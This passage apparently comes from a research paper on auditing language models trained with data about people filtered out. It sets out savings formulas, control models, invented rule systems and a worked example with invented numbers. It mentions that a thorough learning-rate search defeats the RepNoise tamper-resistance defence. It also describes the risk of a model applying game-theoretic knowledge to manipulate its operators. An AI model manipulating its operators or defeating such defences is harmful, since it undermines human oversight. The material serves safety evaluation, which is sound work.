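Testers should also decide in advance what score counts as success. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that this choice can change which input seems to need fewer examples. Small networks learned to recognize handwritten digits from raw pixels, features from a network trained on photographs, or a compressed code from a network trained on the digits themselves. With 60 labelled examples, the compressed code gave the lowest loss, 0.70 compared with 0.88 for the photograph features. With 31,936 examples, it gave the highest, 0.13 compared with 0.05.

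The ranking therefore depended on the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues avoided this by measuring how many examples it took to reach a loss of 0.1 with each input. It took 3,395 with the photograph features and 31,936 with the pixels. The compressed code never reached that loss, so its result is a lower bound of 31,936. A model that fails to reach the target score on questions about people should also get a lower bound, such as "more than ten million tokens".

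Before the lessons begin, every model should learn the answer format on neutral material. The questions might ask which tank holds the water after several valves have opened and closed, with answers in the same form as "in the drawer". Training can stop once nearly all answers follow the format, even if they are wrong. The material has to stay simple, because a story about a gauge that still shows an old reading would already teach much of the reasoning behind false belief.

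Researchers should also tune the learning rate for each model. Rathi and Radford did this, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Deeb and Roger found that a thorough search over learning rates and lengths of training can defeat RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. They reached about the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model. Every model should get the same number of attempts. The questions used to choose the rate should not reappear in the final test, since the best result from many attempts is partly luck.

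Researchers should record the whole learning curve. Plantinga and colleagues tested their speech models every 100 steps and interpolated between the two nearest results to find when each model reached the target of 70%. In false-belief training, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of examples grew, so one result above the target may be a fluke. Researchers could require the model to stay above the target for several tests in a row. A full curve also shows whether the models would rank differently at another target.

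Repeating the lessons with different random seeds, which change the order of the examples, shows how much the count varies between courses of training. It does not show how much the count would vary if the developer pretrained the model again. Plantinga and colleagues trained at least three models from scratch for each combination of languages. Doing this with a large model would be very expensive, so conclusions about a filter will often depend on a single pretraining run.

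The final test should include kinds of questions that weren't in the lessons. If the lessons are about objects that someone moves, the test could add characters who forget, believe a lie or misread a label. These questions also expose shortcuts, such as answering with the first place mentioned in the story. A model that reaches 80% on moved objects but stays near chance on lies has learned quickly only about moved objects.

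### Four comparisons

Researchers can measure the first effort in the savings formula by training a randomly initialized model. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used such models in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* to measure what pretraining contributes. They calculated how much data a model of the same size would need when trained from scratch to match the loss of a pretrained model after fine-tuning. They express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data, which is easy to convert into savings.

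A model that starts from random weights also has to learn to read, which makes the reduction in training steps larger. In experiments by Plantinga and colleagues, a model trained first on German reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than a model that started from random weights. The German model had processed no French before, so the reduction came from what the languages or the tasks had in common.

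The result also depends on how researchers choose the random weights. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier experiment in which a model trained on neural cellular automata, grids of symbols that change according to a fixed local rule, before it trained on text. The extra training lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4% compared with a model trained only on text. Stern and colleagues then drew the starting values of the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, from a narrower distribution. Both models improved, but the text-only model improved more, which closed the gap. A badly initialized random model would similarly exaggerate how much faster a domain-restricted model learns.

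A more strictly filtered model is a better control, because it can already read and reason. Researchers could train several models with increasingly strict filters, much as Rathi and Radford did when they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens from their medical models' training data. If the amount of training the models need to learn about people keeps rising as the filter gets stricter, the looser filters were probably letting useful material through. If it levels off, any remaining speed in learning about people probably has another source.

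This comparison has two problems. First, a stricter filter also removes more useful text, which may make the model slower to learn anything. Researchers can check this by training another model on a corpus with the same amount of text removed at random. Second, both filters may miss the same material, which is harder to rule out. Rathi and Radford note that some text improves a model's abilities in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject, and a classifier trained to recognize the subject would not find such text.

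Researchers can use an unfiltered model, trained on ordinary text, to measure how quickly a model learns the task when it has already read a great deal about people. If the unfiltered model learns no faster than the domain-restricted one, the task probably does not depend much on knowledge of people, and the test cannot show whether the filter worked. If the unfiltered model passes without any lessons, researchers need harder questions.

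The last comparison tests the same domain-restricted model on an invented rule system of equal complexity. A "dax" is a device that stores the latest signal while it is open and keeps that signal while it is closed, even if the signal outside changes. The model has to say which signal the dax will give when it opens again, before a new signal arrives. The dax corresponds to Anna, the signal to the location of the keys, and closing to leaving the room. The same program can generate both sets of questions by swapping the words, so the stories have the same length, the same structure and equally common answers.

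If the model learns about Anna much faster than about the dax, it has an advantage specific to people or to the words used for them. If it learns both at the same speed, the advantage is probably general. Researchers must use a separate copy of the model for each system, because training a copy on one could teach it the rule for the other.

The dax may still be familiar to a model trained on program code, because programs often keep a copy of a value that has since changed elsewhere. A second invented system could use a rule that is equally long but less natural, such as the device giving the second-to-last signal it stored. If a model learns the first system quickly and the second slowly, it has a head start with out-of-date information, which is relevant to false belief even if that head start comes from software.

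### A worked example

Suppose researchers teach four models the concept of false belief and record how many training tokens each needs to answer 80% of varied questions correctly. They also teach the domain-restricted model the dax system. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Subject | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-restricted | False belief | 4 million |
| Randomly initialized | False belief | 400 million |
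| More strictly filtered | False belief | 5 million |
| Unfiltered | False belief | 0.05 million |
| Domain-restricted | Invented system | 3.8 million |

The savings formula gives very different results for the two possible first efforts:

savings against the random model = (400 − 4) ÷ 400 = 99%

savings against the stricter model = (5 − 4) ÷ 5 = 20%

The domain-restricted model needs 396 million fewer tokens than the random one, and the more strictly filtered model needs 395 million fewer. Almost all of the saving therefore remains when the developer removes more material about people. Reporting only the 99% would make the domain-restricted model seem to have a lot of latent knowledge about people.

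Both filters may still have missed the same material, but the result for the invented system, which the model cannot have seen before, makes this less likely. The domain-restricted model needed 3.8 million tokens to learn that system, about 5% fewer than it needed for false belief. If it had already learned much about beliefs from text the filters missed, it should have learned false belief faster than the invented system. Most of its speed therefore seems to be general rather than specific to beliefs.

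The unfiltered model needed one eightieth as many tokens as the domain-restricted one, so the filter made a large difference. If the unfiltered model also took 3 million tokens to learn about the dax, it would have learned about people 60 times as fast as about an invented system with the same structure. That would show that the test can detect knowledge of people when a model has it.

The 20% saving is harder to interpret and may be due to chance. If three runs of the domain-restricted model took 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8 million tokens, and three of the stricter model took 4.1, 5.0 and 5.9 million, the difference between the averages would be only 1.4 times its standard error. With twelve runs each and the same averages and spread, the difference would be nearly three times its standard error, much better evidence that it is real.

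A real difference could still come from general ability. Suppose the more strictly filtered model takes 4.75 million tokens to learn the dax system and the domain-restricted model takes 3.8 million. The domain-restricted model then saves (4.75 − 3.8) ÷ 4.75, or 20%, on that subject too, which suggests that the stricter filter made the other model a slower learner in general. If both models took 3.8 million tokens, the 20% saving would be specific to the lessons about people, and a leak would be the more likely explanation.

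Savings also become a poor measure when they are close to 100%. If better starting weights halved the number of tokens the random model needed, from 400 million to 200 million, savings would fall only from 99% to 98%. Researchers should publish the token counts or their ratio, which would fall from 100:1 to 50:1, because both make the change easy to see.

### Facts and skills

For facts about people, researchers can use the held-out-facts design from unlearning research, which tests a model on facts that its lessons could not have revealed. The facts have to be arbitrary. A model could work out from a table of electricity demand that people sleep at night, but not what colour mourners wear in a particular country or at what age children there start school.

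Small leaks are hard to detect this way. Deeb and Roger tested each model on two sets of 157 questions and estimated a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. A model that knew 5% of the facts and guessed among four options for the rest would score 28.75%, only 3.75 points above chance. By the same formula, reducing the margin to 3.75 points would require nearly 700 questions.

The design does not work for theory of mind, because the training questions can teach the rule behind the test questions. Suppose researchers train a model on 628 false-belief stories and test it on 157 others. A model that knew nothing about false belief could learn from the 628 that people look for an object where they last saw it, and then apply this rule to the rest. A high score would show that the model had learned the rule, but not whether it did so before or during this training. For this reason, Deeb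 and Roger removed skill-based questions from their test of hazardous knowledge. Facts such as mourning colours avoid the problem, because one country's colour does not reveal another's.

Making the test questions less similar to the lessons helps somewhat. For example, researchers could give lessons about moved objects and then ask about hurt feelings or broken promises. But even these questions share some ideas with the lessons, such as that people act on what they believe. The best way to measure how much the lessons taught is to give the same lessons to a more strictly filtered model. If the domain-restricted model then scores 70% on hurt feelings and the stricter one scores 50%, the lessons alone cannot explain the difference. Researchers would still need to compare the two models on an invented system to tell whether the difference comes from knowledge of people or from general ability.

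### Knowledge of other agents

A model trained without data about people may still learn a good deal about agents. A mathematics corpus may include game theory, in which players hide information and reason about what their opponents know. Texts on animal behaviour describe birds that hide food from rivals. A model can learn from planning problems which actions lead to a goal. There seem to be no experiments on how much any of these subjects speeds up learning about people.

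The closest evidence comes from models trained on abstract symbols before text. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), a model trained first on formal logical derivations needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text to reach a mean accuracy of 0.8 than one that started from random weights. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training first on up to 20 million tokens of simple procedures, such as combining two sets, made models learn language and code faster. None of this material describes people, so a model can get faster at learning from human text before it has seen any.

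The effect depends on the material and the amount. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) found that sequences of matching brackets helped models learn language, but too many did harm, and some other kinds of earlier training did not help. Stern and colleagues found that when they tuned the starting weights, brackets and cellular automata still gave models a head start with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not with a billion. They did not test logical derivations, so their results do not contradict those of *Logic Before Language*. Lessons about false belief would probably use far fewer than a billion tokens, and a general head start matters most when there is little text.

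Transfer also varies between subjects. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) fitted a formula that includes a "transfer gap", which is large when training on one kind of data does little to improve performance on another. The gap differed greatly between datasets. Hernandez and colleagues also believe that training on one subject may help with a second more than training on the second helps with the first. A developer therefore cannot assume that game theory helps a model learn about people as much as logic helps it learn language.

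Researchers can measure how much each subject contributes by training one model without game theory, another without animal behaviour and a third without planning, then comparing how quickly all three learn from the same data about people. They can also test models on cases where people depart from game theory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, yet people often reject low ones. A model trained on game theory but not on data about people should quickly learn to predict players who follow the theory, and take longer to learn to predict those who turn down money. A model that learns both equally fast may already have picked up something specific to humans.

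Whether game theory counts as knowledge about humans depends on the claim being made. Being able to calculate an equilibrium for two abstract players does not show that a model understands people. But a few sentences could be enough to tell the model that its operators are such players, and it could then apply everything it knows to them. In an audit, researchers should report knowledge of agents separately and check whether the model applies it to people without further teaching. When assessing the risk of manipulation, they should count knowledge of agents as knowledge about humans, because it reduces what the model still has to learn.

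### What each result permits

Researchers do not need a control to conclude that a model offers little protection if it can learn about false belief from a small amount of text. In the worked example, the domain-restricted model can do so from 4 million tokens, which is about 3 million words, or roughly thirty novels. Anyone with the weights and that much suitable text could teach it. The risk to people it might manipulate is the same whether it learned quickly because of a leaky filter or because of its practice with program code.

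The token count alone cannot support a claim about what the model now knows, such as that the filter failed or that the finished model knows almost nothing about people. To support such a claim, researchers have to teach the model and the controls the same lessons with the same training method, then compare how many tokens each one needs. The table lists the main results, their rival explanations and the comparison that would distinguish between them.

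| Result for the domain-restricted model | Rival explanations | Comparison that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster than a random model | Knowledge of people, or a general ability to read and reason | The same model on an invented system, and a more strictly filtered model on the same lessons |
| Faster than a more strictly filtered model | A leak in the looser filter, loss of general ability in the stricter model, or chance | Both models on an invented system, with more runs |
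| Faster on people than on an invented system | Text about people, familiar words, or knowledge of other agents | Invented systems in familiar words, and models trained without game theory, animal behaviour or planning |
| As fast as an unfiltered model | A failed filter, or a task that needs little knowledge of people | Both models on an invented system and on more varied questions about people |
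| Fast on familiar kinds of question but poor on new ones | A shortcut, or a skill limited to one kind of story | Questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Slow on people and on an invented system | General slowness, damage to the model, or a bad learning rate | A wider search for the learning rate, and other new subjects |
| Slow on people but not on an invented system | Little relevant knowledge, or training against text about people, as in DETER | The training record, and the starting loss of a never-exposed control |
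| Never reaches the target score | A missing ability, or lessons that are too few or too poor | An unfiltered model on the same lessons, and the restricted model on more and better ones |
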